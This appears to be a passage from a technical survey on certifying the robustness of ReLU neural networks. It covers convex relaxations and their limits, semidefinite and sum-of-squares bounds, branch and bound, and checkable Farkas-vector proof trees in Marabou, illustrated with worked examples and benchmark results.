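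The networks were small even by 2019 standards, and optimised slopes now approach such bounds with far less computation. But Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) note in *(DNN)²* that linear relaxations still face the barrier, and that verifiers usually address it with branch and bound, which takes exponential time in the worst case.

### A loose bound depends on the network too

The two networks at ε = 0.1 have the same architecture, input set and bounding method, but different weights. The best triangle bound is 2.8 points above the true error for the network trained against the dual bound, and at least 27 points above it for the adversarially trained network. Looseness therefore depends on both the bound and the network. Tang (2022), in *On the tightness of linear relaxation based robustness certification methods*, reaches a similar conclusion mathematically, deriving a limit on the gap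 that depends on the width of each layer's relaxation. Training against the bound favours weights that keep these widths small where they matter.

Because of this gap, certified error rates can exaggerate the difference between two networks. For the adversarially trained network, the method could not certify 61.59% of the images, but at least 27 percentage points of that figure come from images on which the network is robust. The certified rates still rank the two networks correctly, because the true error is at least 16.25% for this network and 14.45% for the other. But they make the adversarially trained network look more than three times as bad, while the true ratio is between 1.1 and 2.4.

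A tight bound does not mean the network is accurate. At ε = 0.3, the best triangle bound is within a third of a percentage point of the exact error, but the network misclassifies 39% of unperturbed images.

Salman and colleagues point out that the barrier need not limit people who can train the network themselves, since they may find one for which the relaxation is accurate. The barrier is a more serious problem for someone who must certify an existing network.

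### Which functions allow exact bounds

Many networks compute the same function, and the relaxation may be exact for one and loose for another. The running example may therefore just be a poor way to compute a maximum. In *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023) studied which functions have at least one network with exact bounds. They call a relaxation precise for a network if, on every box of inputs, its lower and upper bounds equal the true minimum and maximum. They consider continuous piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight pieces joined without jumps and are exactly the functions that ReLU networks compute.

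For functions of a single input, the answer depends on the relaxation:

| Relaxation | Monotone functions | Convex functions | All piecewise-linear functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | Yes | No | No |
| CROWN with a fixed lower line | Yes | Yes | Open |
| Triangle | Yes | Yes | Open |
| All neurons in a layer jointly | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The positive results come from explicit constructions. A ramp is a function that stays at 0, rises in a straight line and then stays at a height β. The network β − ReLU(β − s·ReLU(x − a)) computes a ramp that starts at a and has slope s. The inner ReLU cuts the function off at 0 and the outer one at β. Interval arithmetic bounds this network exactly because x occurs only once, so there are no repeated occurrences to treat as independent. Any increasing piecewise-linear function is a constant plus a sum of ramps, one for each straight piece.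 On any interval, every ramp is lowest at the left end and highest at the right end, so adding their separate bounds gives the exact bounds of the sum.

The absolute value |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) shows how the triangle relaxation can improve on interval arithmetic. On the interval from −1 to 1, each ReLU reaches 1, but at opposite ends. Interval arithmetic adds the two maxima and gets 2, although |x| never exceeds 1 there. Earlier work that Baader and colleagues cite proves that every other network for |x| has the same problem. The triangle's upper lines are (x + 1)/2 and (1 − x)/2, which add up to exactly 1. This works for every convex function of one input, because each upper line joins the ends of a graph, and the sum of two such lines joins the ends of the summed function's graph.

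Relaxations also differ in how many networks for the same function they can analyse exactly. In a one-layer network for a convex function, each ReLU can be active to the left or right of its bend, so a function with 20 bends has about a million such networks. The triangle relaxation is exact for all of them, while CROWN with its lower line fixed at zero is exact for only one. Baader and colleagues suggest that training with tighter relaxations could therefore find better networks, if the optimisation problems it causes can be overcome.

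With two inputs, even the triangle fails on very simple functions. Baader and colleagues prove that no finite ReLU network computes max(x1, x2) with exact triangle bounds on every box. The proof assumes that such a network exists and reduces it to the running example:

1. A finite network divides the plane into finitely many regions on which it is linear. Some point on the diagonal x1 = x2 therefore has a small square around it in which each ReLU is either stable or switches exactly on the diagonal. If the square is small enough, the relaxation's own limits also show that the stable ReLUs are stable.
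2. Inside the square, every ReLU that still matters switches where z = x1 − x2 is zero. Sums of such ReLUs, and ReLUs applied to such sums, simplify to a multiple of z plus a multiple of ReLU(z). The simplified network has triangle bounds at least as tight as the original's.
3. What remains has the form b + w1x1 + w2x2 + αReLU(x1 − x2). After shifting and rescaling the square, the output at (0, 0) requires b = 0. The region where x2 is larger requires w1 = 0 and w2 = 1, and the region where x1 is larger requires α = 1.
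4. The result is x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), whose triangle bound on the unit square is 1.5. The original network's bounds were no tighter, so they were not exact.

Adding layers or neurons, or changing the weights, therefore cannot remove the gap completely. The function itself does not cause the gap. It is convex and never decreases when an input increases, so its exact maximum on a box is its value at the top corner.

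The words "on every box" are necessary in this theorem because an extra ReLU can make the bound exact on one box. Capping the running example's output at 1, as in 1 − ReLU(1 − y), makes the triangle bound on the unit square exactly 1 without changing the function there. But the designer has to know the answer in advance to choose the cap, and the cap doesn't help on smaller boxes. If both inputs lie between 0 and 0.5, the bound is still 0.75, although the true maximum is 0.5. Relaxing neurons jointly is exact for some networks that compute a maximum, but Mao and colleagues prove that every fixed convex relaxation is inexact for some network.

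Most specifications also don't need exactness. Baader and colleagues cite an earlier theorem that for any continuous function on a closed, bounded input set and any positive tolerance, some finite ReLU network approximates the function so closely that even interval arithmetic gives bounds within the tolerance of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box. With a tolerance of 0.1, such a network for the maximum function would have a certified limit of at most 1.1 on the unit square, enough to prove the specification of 1.2. The theorem guarantees only that the network exists, and ordinary training may never find it.

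## Tighter relaxations and what they cost

Someone who must certify an existing network cannot change its weights, but can use a tighter relaxation. Tighter relaxations add constraints that restore connections the triangle relaxation loses, such as the one between z and x2 in the running example. Each added constraint has its own multiplier, so the certificate is longer and takes more computation to find.

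### One neuron and all of its inputs

Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, still relax one neuron at a time, but they describe it by its separate inputs instead of their weighted sum z. They derive the smallest convex set that contains every combination of inputs and output when the inputs range over a box. The lower sides are the triangle's, v ≥ 0 and v ≥ z, but there can be many upper sides. The running example has two:

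v ≤ x1 and v ≤ 1 − x2.

The first holds because x2 is at least 0, and the second is the constraint that gave the exact bound y ≤ 1 above. Their average, v ≤ (x1 − x2 + 1)/2, is the upper side of the triangle, and it is weaker than the two inequalities together. The dual certificate for the exact bound has a multiplier of 1 on the second inequality and 0 on the first.

For a neuron with more inputs, let loᵢ and hiᵢ be the ends of input i's range at which wᵢxᵢ is smallest and largest. For any set I of inputs, let ℓ(I) be the value of z when the inputs in I are at their low ends and all others are at their high ends. Each upper side comes from a set I and one further input h such that ℓ(I) is at least zero but becomes negative when h joins the set:

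v ≤ Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − loᵢ) + ℓ(I)·(x_h − lo_h)/(hi_h − lo_h), with the sum over I.

A checker can confirm that such an inequality is valid by computing two sums, one for each sign condition.

A neuron with 100 inputs can have about 5 × 10³⁰ of these inequalities, far too many to list, but a program can quickly find the one that a given false point violates most. It sorts the inputs by how far each lies from its low end towards its high end, then adds them to I in that order until the next input, h, would make ℓ(I) negative. At the triangle's false point, x1 = x2 = 1 and v = 0.5, x2 is at its low end because a large x2 makes z small. It enters I first and brings ℓ(I) to 0. Adding x1 would give −1, so x1 is h, and the formula gives v ≤ 1 − x2. The right side is 0 at the false point, which excludes v = 0.5.

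Tjandraatmadja and colleagues used the inequalities in two verifiers. The first solves the triangle's linear program, adds the most violated inequality for each neuron and solves again, for three rounds. The second makes a CROWN-style backward pass and replaces a neuron's upper line with one of the new inequalities. The table gives the number of images certified, out of the first 1,000 in each test set, and the average time per image. The last column counts the images on which an attack failed, and no verifier can certify more than that. The first two networks are fully connected, and their names give the number of layers and the number of neurons per layer.

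| Network | Backward pass | With new inequalities | Triangle program | With new inequalities | Attack failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST 6×100 | 160 (0.7 s) | 279 (9 s) | 201 (51 s) | 429 (137 s) | 842 |
| MNIST 9×200 | 259 (6 s) | 392 (57 s) | 307 (2,825 s) | 528 (3,451 s) | 911 |
| MNIST, large convolutional | 652 (7 s) | 691 (16 s) | 743 (25 s) | 771 (102 s) | 831 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional | 359 (3 s) | 390 (15 s) | 373 (38 s) | 398 (105 s) | 482 |

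On six of the seven networks tested, the improved backward pass certified more images than the full triangle program, and in much less time. It therefore overcomes the barrier that Salman and colleagues described. Adding the inequalities to the linear program made it 1.2 to 4 times slower. The best method still left 383 of the 911 unbroken images on the 9×200 network undecided.

Mao and colleagues show that if a network computes the maximum of any number of inputs between 0 and 1 by taking the maximum of two numbers at a time, one such relaxed neuron per layer is enough to bound the result exactly. In that network, each new input varies independently of the maximum so far. In most deep networks, a neuron's inputs are outputs of the previous layer that rise and fall together, so a box around them includes combinations that never occur.

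### Several neurons at once

Some false points are wrong only as a combination. The network

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2) − x1

computes the larger of |x1| and |x2|, so its maximum is 1 when both inputs lie between −1 and 1. At (0, 0) both ReLUs should output 0, but a relaxation of single neurons lets each of them output 1. For the first neuron, 1 is the average of its outputs at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), which are 2 and 0. For the second, it is the average of its outputs at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The relaxed network therefore reaches 2. The inequalities of Tjandraatmadja and colleagues don't lower this bound, because each neuron's value is possible in its own convex set. No single mixture of inputs produces both values.

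The joint constraint v1 + v2 − x1 ≤ 1 excludes the combination and gives the exact bound. The constraint holds because the left side equals x1 if both neurons are on, −x1 if neither is, and x2 or −x2 if only one is, so it never exceeds 1. A checker that verifies joint constraints this way may have to go through 2^k cases for k neurons.

Finding such constraints for the whole network takes a lot of computation. Shmuel and Katz (2026), in *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, compute them for only two or three neurons at a time. They choose these neurons by adapting the scores that branch and bound uses to decide which neuron to split. For each chosen neuron, they take the output minus a multiple of the pre-activation, then add or subtract these expressions across neurons. With d neurons, there are 3^d − 2d − 1 combinations of at least two, which is 4 for two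 neurons, 20 for three and 72 for four. For each combination, a dual method finds a valid limit in every on/off case, and the program keeps the weakest one. In the small network above, one such combination, v1 − z1/2 + v2 − z2/2, is the left side of the joint constraint.

Shmuel and Katz built this into Marabou, a complete verifier, and used it once per query before Marabou began splitting cases. They ran 344 robustness queries on small, fully connected MNIST networks, with a limit of 235 minutes per query. Marabou solved 202 queries with single-neuron bounds, 301 with the partial joint constraints, and only 94 with joint constraints for nearly all neurons, mostly because it ran out of time. The extra constraints slowed Marabou down on many easy queries. On one network with multiplication and softmax units, however, Marabou solved all 36 queries with constraints for nearly all neurons and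 29 with the partial version, so the partial version can leave out constraints that matter.

In a joint constraint, the choice of variables matters as well as the number of neurons. Mao and colleagues point out that an earlier method, k-ReLU, links only unstable neurons and their own pre-activations. The running example has one unstable neuron, so k-ReLU still gives 1.5.

### Quadratic constraints and the lifted matrix

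Three conditions exactly describe a ReLU with input z and output v: v ≥ 0, v ≥ z and v(v − z) = 0. The third forces v to equal either 0 or z. An input's range can also be written as a quadratic condition, such as x1(1 − x1) ≥ 0 for an input x1 between 0 and 1. A dual with multipliers on these conditions can use products of variables, which linear methods cannot do.

In the running example, multipliers of 1 on each input condition and 2 on the ReLU condition give

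1.25 − y = (x1 − v − 1/2)² + (y − 1)² + x1(1 − x1) + x2(1 − x2) + 2v(x1 − x2 − v),

where y = x2 + v. Anyone can confirm this identity by multiplying it out. The squares are never negative, the next two terms are never negative on the unit square, and the last is zero whenever v is the ReLU's true output. Therefore y never exceeds 1.25. The best multipliers, 1/√2 for the inputs and √2 for the ReLU, lower the bound to (1 + √2)/2, or about 1.207. This is much tighter than the triangle's 1.5, but it narrowly fails to prove the specification of 1.2.

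The same relaxation can also be described using the lifted matrix, a table of all products of two entries from a list containing the number 1, the inputs and the neurons' outputs. Every quadratic condition on the network is a linear condition on the matrix's entries. A matrix built from actual values has rank 1, meaning that each row is a multiple of the original list. It is also positive semidefinite, meaning that for any weights a, the sum of aᵢaⱼ times entry (i, j) is never negative, because for actual values this sum is a square. A semidefinite relaxation drops the rank condition but still requires the matrix to be positive semidefinite. Chiu and Zhang (2023) explain in *Tight Certification of Adversarially Trained Neural Networks via Nonconvex Low-Rank Semidefinite Relaxations* that the rank condition makes the problem hard, and that with it the problem is exactly the original one.

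The dual certificate involves an eigenvalue. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, first rescale the network's N inputs and neuron outputs to lie between −1 and 1. For fixed multipliers, the penalised objective is then c + ½wᵀMw, where w is the list consisting of 1 and the N values, and the multipliers determine the number c and the matrix M. The product wᵀMw is at most M's largest eigenvalue, e, times the squared length of w, and that squared length is at most N + 1. The worst case is therefore at most

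c + ½(N + 1)·max(0, e).

Every choice of non-negative multipliers gives a valid bound, as weak duality requires. Dathathri and colleagues add further multipliers that tighten the formula.

General-purpose solvers for such problems need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons and time that grows with the sixth. For 10,000 neurons, they would need about 10 petabytes of memory. Dathathri and colleagues avoid writing out the matrix, so their memory use grows only linearly with the number of neurons. They estimate the eigenvalue with the Lanczos method, an iterative procedure that needs only the matrix's products with vectors. Each product takes about as much computation as a forward and a backward pass through the network.

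Estimating the eigenvalue took 0.2 seconds per step on a large convolutional network, while calculating it exactly took five minutes. The researchers used the estimate during the search and the exact calculation for the bounds they reported. The exact calculation matters for a certificate because an estimate that is slightly too low could make the bound false.

The table shows the share of 500 test images that each network classifies correctly under perturbation. The attack column is an upper limit on this accuracy, and the other columns are certified lower limits.

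| Network and ε | Attack | Semidefinite bound | Triangle program |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, trained for linear bounds, 0.1 | 81.2% | 80.2% | 79.4% |
| MNIST, fully connected, adversarial training, 0.1 | 93.4% | 91.0% | 26.6% |
| MNIST, convolutional, adversarial training, 0.1 | 95.2% | 87.8% | 0.4% |
| CIFAR-10, larger convolutional, adversarial training, 2/255 | 64.0% | 32.8% | 2.2% |

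The semidefinite bound made little difference for the network trained to suit linear bounds. For the others, it made a nearly useless certificate informative. Computing it took up to three hours per problem on a graphics processor for the convolutional networks, which had 10,000 to 20,000 neurons. The gap between certificate and attack was much wider on the larger network, and it widened further in preliminary tests on bigger ones.

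Chiu and Zhang reduced the computation in another way, by replacing the lifted matrix with the product of a tall, narrow matrix and its transpose. The narrow matrix had at most ten columns in their tests. This leaves far fewer variables, but the problem is no longer convex, so a solver may stop at a point that is not optimal, where the objective value is not a valid bound. The solver also returns multipliers, and any valid multipliers give a bound after a correction based on an eigenvalue, so the guarantee holds even if the solver misses the optimum. They tested the method on an adversarially trained network from the experiments of Salman and colleagues, with a limit on the Euclidean length of the perturbation instead of a separate limit for each pixel. It certified an accuracy of 76.2%, against 20.9% for linear relaxation and 67.2% for α,β-CROWN with branch and bound. An attack showed that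 the true figure was at most 77.4%.

### Non-negative products and higher degrees

The lifted matrix that attains 1.207 in the running example has entries of about 0.854 for each of x1 and x2 and about 0.604 for their product. These values make (1 − x1)(1 − x2) about −0.10, which is impossible because neither factor can be negative. A doubly non-negative relaxation excludes such matrices by requiring the products of all non-negative quantities to be non-negative.

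In *(DNN)²*, Zhang and colleagues tested this relaxation on random networks with two inputs, starting from a single hidden layer of ten neurons and varying the width and depth. With 100 networks of each shape, the relaxation gave the exact answer in all but two cases, while the ordinary semidefinite bound became looser as the networks grew. But the networks were tiny and untrained, so the result may not carry over to networks that people use.

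The main obstacle is the amount of computation required. A direct solver ran out of memory on a network with 11 hidden layers of 11 neurons each. Zhang and colleagues therefore used a narrow matrix with two columns, and found the relaxation's best value in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network's shape. They then had to prove that the value was the best. The extra constraints allow many sets of multipliers at the same solution, and the set that the solver returns may fail to prove optimality even if another set would succeed. They searched for a suitable set by maximising an eigenvalue, which in these experiments meant solving a semidefinite program as large as the one they had avoided. The search can stop at the first suitable set, but a fast method for finding one is still future work.

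The identity that proved y ≤ 1.25 is a sum-of-squares certificate. In such a certificate, the bound minus the output equals a sum of squares, plus each non-negative condition times its own sum of squares, plus each equality times any polynomial. The identity for y ≤ 1.25 has degree 2 and uses only constants as multipliers. A certificate of order 2 may have degree 4, which allows squares of quadratic expressions. Under standard conditions, the best bound approaches the exact maximum as the order rises, but the number of unknown coefficients also grows quickly.

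Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2026), in *Order-2 Tightness of Block-Sparse SOS Relaxations for One-Layer ReLU Network Verification*, prove that the order-2 relaxation is exact for some networks with one hidden layer. The theorem requires that each unstable neuron share inputs with at most one other unstable neuron. The shared inputs must affect both neurons through the same weighted sum, and each neuron's private inputs must be able to switch it on or off whatever the shared inputs are. The theorem also restricts how the specification depends on the inputs. Under these conditions, the certificate splits into pieces for single neurons and pairs. The paper's worked example has four inputs and four hidden neurons, and its exact maximum is 13/2. The conditions rule out ordinary fully connected layers, in which every neuron receives every input. A designer could aim for the required structure, but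 the theorem doesn't provide a method for existing networks.

### Semidefinite bounds inside a backward pass

Chiu and colleagues add semidefinite constraints to bound propagation, one layer at a time. Their method mainly addresses perturbations of limited Euclidean length, for which the input set is a ball. Multiplying by a layer's weights turns the ball into an ellipsoid, usually a tilted one. α-CROWN encloses it in a box, and an earlier method from 2025, SDP-CROWN, adds an ellipsoid whose axes must be parallel to the coordinate axes. Both enclosures can contain large regions that no input reaches. The new method keeps the tilted shape by requiring the pre-activations to come from a point in the previous layer's ellipsoid.

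An exact treatment would require one multiplier at every layer to be at least the largest eigenvalue of a big matrix. Chiu and colleagues use a simpler test. For any symmetric matrix, the largest eigenvalue is at most the largest row total, where a row's total is its diagonal entry plus the absolute values of its other entries. A multiplier that exceeds every row total is therefore large enough. The search can also rescale the rows to tighten the test. The resulting bound is somewhat looser than the exact one but still valid, and computing it takes only additions and multiplications that suit a graphics processor.

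On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network with perturbations up to 32/255 in length, α-CROWN certified 0.5% of images in 2.5 seconds each, SDP-CROWN certified 9% in 8 seconds, and the new method certified 39.5% in 25 seconds. β-CROWN, which uses branch and bound, certified 12.5% with up to 150 seconds per image. With branch and bound added, the new method certified 49%. The upper limit from the attack was 63.5%. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, the new method alone certified 90.5%, and the upper limit was 98.5%.

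### Errors of any size

Every practical relaxation can fail badly on some network. Mao and colleagues proved this for relaxations that handle a few layers at a time, however tightly they treat each group. The proof starts with the tightest possible convex relaxation of a single layer, which is the smallest convex set containing the joint behaviour of all the layer's neurons.

Their example has two inputs, each between −1 and 1. The first layer computes

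u1 = ReLU(−x1 − 1.5x2 − 0.5) and u2 = ReLU(−x1 + 1.5x2 − 0.5),

and the rest of the network computes |u1 − 1| + |u2 − 1|. The two pre-activations add up to −2x1 − 1, which is at most 1. If both neurons are on, u1 + u2 is therefore at most 1 and the output is at least 1. If either is off, its term alone contributes 1. The true minimum is 1.

The inputs (−1, −1) and (−1, 1) produce (2, 0) and (0, 2) in the first layer. Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (1, 1), where the output would be 0. Constraints on later layers cannot remove this point, because they start from the first layer's convex set. The relaxed minimum is therefore at most 0. Multiplying the final weights by 1,000 raises the error from 1 to 1,000, so no limit on the error holds for all networks.

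Relaxing several consecutive layers together doesn't solve the problem. Mao and colleagues show this by adding layers that pass their inputs on unchanged, until no group of layers spans both halves of the network. Their argument holds even if each group may contain 99% of the layers. They checked all their proofs with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments, and extended the result to sigmoid and tanh activations.

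The theorem does not cover relaxations that link all the layers at once, as the lifted matrix does. Zhang and colleagues base the doubly non-negative relaxation on an exact convex formulation of that kind, but solving the exact formulation is NP-hard, like the original problem. The theorem also concerns networks constructed as hard cases, so it doesn't predict the error on a trained network.

Mao and colleagues give two remedies. The first adds neurons that clip the output to its exact range, as the cap does in the running example. This makes the best single-layer relaxation exact, but the designer must again know the range in advance, so the remedy is useful mainly as a proof that suitable networks exist.

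The second remedy splits the input set into convex pieces, chosen so that each layer maps every piece to a convex set. The best single-layer relaxation is then exact on each piece, and the smallest lower bound is the true minimum. In the example, three pieces are enough: one where the second neuron is off, one where only the second is on, and one where both are on. The first layer maps these pieces to two line segments and a triangle, and the minimum on each is 1.

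A verifier that relaxes neurons one at a time, and stops splitting a piece only when every neuron is stable, needs at least six pieces for the same network. Under these stopping rules, Mao and colleagues prove that the joint relaxation never needs more pieces in the worst case, and they give an example where it needs exponentially fewer. But each piece takes more computation to bound with the joint relaxation, so a verifier saves time only if the reduction in pieces outweighs the extra work on each one.

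## Proof trees and Farkas vectors that a small program can check

A verifier can also keep a fast relaxation and remove its error by splitting the problem into cases. This approach, called branch and bound, makes the verifier complete. The certificate then becomes a tree of cases, with separate multipliers at the end of every branch.

### Splitting on the sign of a neuron

A verifier can replace a problem that has an unstable neuron with two problems in which that neuron is stable. In the running example, the only such neuron has pre-activation z = x1 − x2. If x1 ≥ x2, then z lies between 0 and 1 and the ReLU outputs z. The penalised objective becomes

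[μx1 + (1 − μ)x2] + (1 − μ)z,

and μ = 1 reduces it to x1, which is at most 1. If x1 ≤ x2, the ReLU outputs 0. The objective becomes

[μx1 + (1 − μ)x2] − μz,

and μ = 0 reduces it to x2, which is also at most 1. Every input belongs to at least one case, so the output never exceeds 1 and the specification of 1.2 holds. Without the split, a single multiplier had to work on both sides of zero, and the best compromise gave 1.5.

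Branch and bound applies this step repeatedly. The verifier bounds the whole problem and stops if the bound proves the specification. Otherwise it splits the problem on an unstable neuron and treats each of the two cases the same way. The process must end, because a network has finitely many neurons. Once a case fixes the sign of every neuron, the network is linear in that case, and solving a linear program gives the exact maximum. If the maximum violates the specification, the input that attains it is a counterexample.

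A verifier can split the input box instead, as *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* describes for control problems. Smaller boxes give tighter relaxations. In the running example, halving both input ranges produces four boxes. Three have bounds of at most 1, but the box from 0.5 to 1 in both inputs has a triangle bound of 1.25. Dividing that box into four lowers its bound to 1.125, which proves the specification with seven boxes, compared with two cases when splitting on the neuron. Splitting the input box could never prove a limit of exactly 1, because a box of side h at the corner (1, 1) has a bound of 1 + h/2, however small h is.

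### Multipliers for splits and cuts

Bound propagation needs an extra multiplier to make full use of a split. Take the claim that y ≥ x1, or x1 − y ≤ 0, in the case x1 ≤ x2. The ReLU outputs 0, so y = x2 and the backward pass arrives at x1 − x2. Over the whole square this reaches 1, at the input (1, 0), which lies outside the case. β-CROWN corrects the error by adding a multiple of the split constraint. Since z ≤ 0 in this case, −βz is never negative for β ≥ 0, and adding it preserves a valid upper bound:

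x1 − x2 − β(x1 − x2) = (1 − β)(x1 − x2).

At β = 1 the bound is 0, which proves the claim for this case.

β-CROWN changes the earlier backward-pass rules for split neurons. If a split turned the neuron off, it replaces μ = 0 with μ = −β, and if a split turned the neuron on, it replaces μ = λ with μ = λ + β. Neither change adds anything to the bound at that neuron. Every non-negative β gives a valid bound, so the verifier can tune β and the slopes α together by gradient descent and stop at any time.

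Other techniques reduce the number of splits. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists two methods that α,β-CROWN uses to add cutting planes, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS. A cutting plane, such as v ≤ 1 − x2 in the running example, is an extra linear inequality that every possible counterexample satisfies but some false points violate. GCP-CROWN gives each cut its own non-negative multiplier in the backward pass. BICCOS derives cuts from cases that the search has already proved. For example, if the search has proved that no counterexample has neuron A on and neuron B off, then every counterexample satisfies a ≤ b, where a and b equal 1 for "on" and 0 for "off". The verifier can use this inequality in all remaining cases.

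Clip-and-Verify, a related technique, uses linear inequalities to shrink the input box. In the running example, a counterexample would need y > 1.2, and the triangle bound is y ≤ (x1 + x2 + 1)/2, so x1 + x2 must exceed 1.4 and each input must exceed 0.4. On this smaller box the triangle bound falls to 1.3, and a counterexample would need both inputs to exceed 0.8. Shrinking the box again lowers the bound to 1.1, which is below 1.2, so no counterexample exists. Clipping therefore proves the specification without a split, but a checker would have to confirm every clipping step.

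### The Farkas lemma

Verifiers based on linear programming usually look for a contradiction instead of a bound. They add the negation of the specification, here y ≥ 1.2, to the network's constraints and check whether any solution remains. If none does, the specification holds, and the Farkas lemma gives a way to prove that no solution exists.

Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, use a version of the lemma suited to networks. Let V be the list of all variables, each with a lower and an upper limit, and let A·V = 0 collect the linear equations. Exactly one of the following is true:

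- Some V within the limits satisfies A·V = 0.
- Some list of weights w, with one weight per equation, makes the largest value of wᵀA·V within the limits negative.

The weights are the Farkas vector. They rule out a solution because any V that satisfied every equation would make every weighted sum of the equations 0, not negative. A checker relies only on this argument, which is weak duality again. The harder half of the lemma guarantees that suitable weights exist whenever there is no solution.

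The harder half can be proved with a separating hyperplane. Each V within the limits produces a vector of errors, A·V, with one error per equation. These vectors form a closed convex set, and a solution exists only if the set contains the zero vector. If it does not, a hyperplane, or flat surface, separates the set from the zero vector, and w is perpendicular to it.

In the running example, two equations describe the network in both cases:

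z − x1 + x2 = 0 and y − x2 − v = 0.

For x1 ≥ x2, the split adds v − z = 0. The three equations then sum to y − x1 = 0, so 1.2 ≤ y ≤ 1, which is impossible. For x1 ≤ x2, the split sets both limits of v to 0. The second equation then gives y = x2, so again 1.2 ≤ y ≤ 1.

As Farkas vectors, the weights are (−1, −1, −1) in the first case and (0, −1) in the second. They produce x1 − y and x2 + v − y, each with a maximum of 1 − 1.2 = −0.2. The weights on the first equation, −1 and 0, are the negatives of the multipliers μ = 1 and μ = 0.

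### The proof tree and its checker

Isac and colleagues extended Marabou to write such proofs while it searches. The proof is a tree that mirrors the search. Its root holds the original problem, each branching point records a split on one ReLU, and each leaf holds a Farkas vector or identifies a variable whose bounds already conflict.

The worked example is the network ReLU(−2·ReLU(x1 − x2)), with x1 between 2 and 3 and x2 between −1 and 1. The proof must show that the output cannot lie between 0.25 and 0.5. The first ReLU cannot be off, because that requires x1 − x2 to be at most 0, and the input limits make it at least 1. If the first ReLU is on, its output is at least 1, so the second ReLU receives at most −2 and cannot be on. If the second ReLU is off, it outputs 0, which is below 0.25. The proof tree has one leaf for each of these three cases.

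Marabou also tightens variable limits during the search, sometimes thousands of times. Storing a separate proof for every new limit would use too much memory, so the extended Marabou keeps two vectors for each variable, one for its current lower limit and one for its current upper limit. Each vector derives its limit directly from the limits that the problem and the splits impose. A Farkas vector cannot justify a limit that depends on the shape of the ReLU, such as "z is never positive, so v is 0". The proof records such a step as a lemma, with a Farkas vector for the limit on z and the name of the rule that gives the limit on v.

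The checker walks through the tree as follows:

1. It confirms that the constraints at the root match the problem.
2. At each branching point, it confirms that the two branches are the "on" and "off" cases of a ReLU in the network, then updates the equations and limits for each branch.
3. It checks each lemma's Farkas vector and confirms that the rule is on an agreed list.
4. At each leaf, it multiplies the Farkas vector by the equations, inserts the limit that makes each term largest, and confirms that the total is negative.

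The checker doesn't search for weights or choose which neuron to split. It also needs no division, which makes its arithmetic more stable. By contrast, Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer, in *Generating and Checking DNN Verification Proofs*, put verification tools at more than 20,000 lines of code and cite several reports of tools that declared unsafe networks safe.

The tests used ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance with 300 ReLUs each. Marabou reported that the specification held in 113 of 180 problems. The proofs had more than 1.46 million leaves, about 13,000 per problem, and the checker rejected 77 of them, spread over 16 problems. A separate solver with sound arithmetic, cvc5, then proved each of the 77 cases in under 20 seconds, so Marabou's conclusions were right although some of its Farkas vectors were wrong. Producing proofs added 5.7% to the running time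 on average, and checking took 66.5% less time than solving.

These proofs don't cover Marabou's preprocessing, which simplifies the problem before the search starts. An error there could give the checker a valid proof about the wrong problem.

### Why a tree can grow exponentially

Each split can double the number of cases, so a tree that splits on k neurons can have 2^k leaves. Some very simple guarantees require a tree this large. Take n separate copies of the running example, each with its own two inputs, and add their outputs. The largest total is n. The triangle relaxation contributes 1 to the bound for each copy whose neuron the verifier has split and 1.5 for each copy whose neuron it has not. A single unsplit neuron therefore leaves the bound at n + 0.5. To prove that the total never exceeds n + 0.2, the verifier must split all n neurons on the path to every leaf, which produces 2^n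 leaves. That is about a million for 20 copies and 2 × 10^90 for 300 copies, which have as many ReLUs in total as one ACAS Xu network.

A checker could verify any one of these leaves quickly, but nobody could store or read the whole tree. The guarantee also has a short proof, because adding the cut v ≤ 1 − x2 for each copy gives exactly n without any splits. A better proof format helps here, although no format can keep every certificate short unless NP equals coNP.

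Real problems fall between these extremes. The average ACAS Xu proof had about as many leaves as a full split on 14 neurons. But *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that recording a whole proof may take a lot of memory even for small networks.

### Removing unused steps

Much of a proof may be unnecessary, because Marabou stores lemmas as it derives them, before it can determine whether any contradiction will use them. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) delete the lemmas that a proof doesn't need. They work backwards from each leaf to find which limits its Farkas vector uses, which lemmas produced those limits, and which earlier lemmas those depend on.

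A second step uses the slack in each contradiction to remove unneeded dependencies. Suppose a leaf's weighted sum has a maximum of −2, which would rise to −1 if one lemma's limit were replaced by the older, looser one. The maximum would still be negative, so the leaf does not need the lemma. The program removes dependencies in order of their contribution, starting with the smallest, until removing another would leave no contradiction.

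The table gives averages over the problems that every tested version solved. Proof size is the total number of Farkas vectors for leaves and lemmas.

| Benchmark | Original size | Reduced size | Original checking time | Reduced checking time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, collision avoidance | 302,021 | 52,890 | 66 s | 7.8 s |
| CERSYVE, control systems | 163,592 | 51,284 | 14 s | 2.6 s |
| CORA, handwritten digits | 49,202 | 8,820 | 1,633 s | 266 s |
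| MaxLeaky, wine types | 55,343 | 34,852 | 2.7 s | 1.9 s |
| Robot navigation | 25,550 | 8,017 | 0.32 s | 0.11 s |
| SafeNLP, short texts | 55,067 | 10,119 | 5.9 s | 1.0 s |

The CORA network had seven layers of 250 ReLUs. Its original proofs took longer to check than to find (1,633 seconds against 1,278), so checking is not always quicker. Minimising the proofs made them quicker to check than to find, but increased solving time by 24%.

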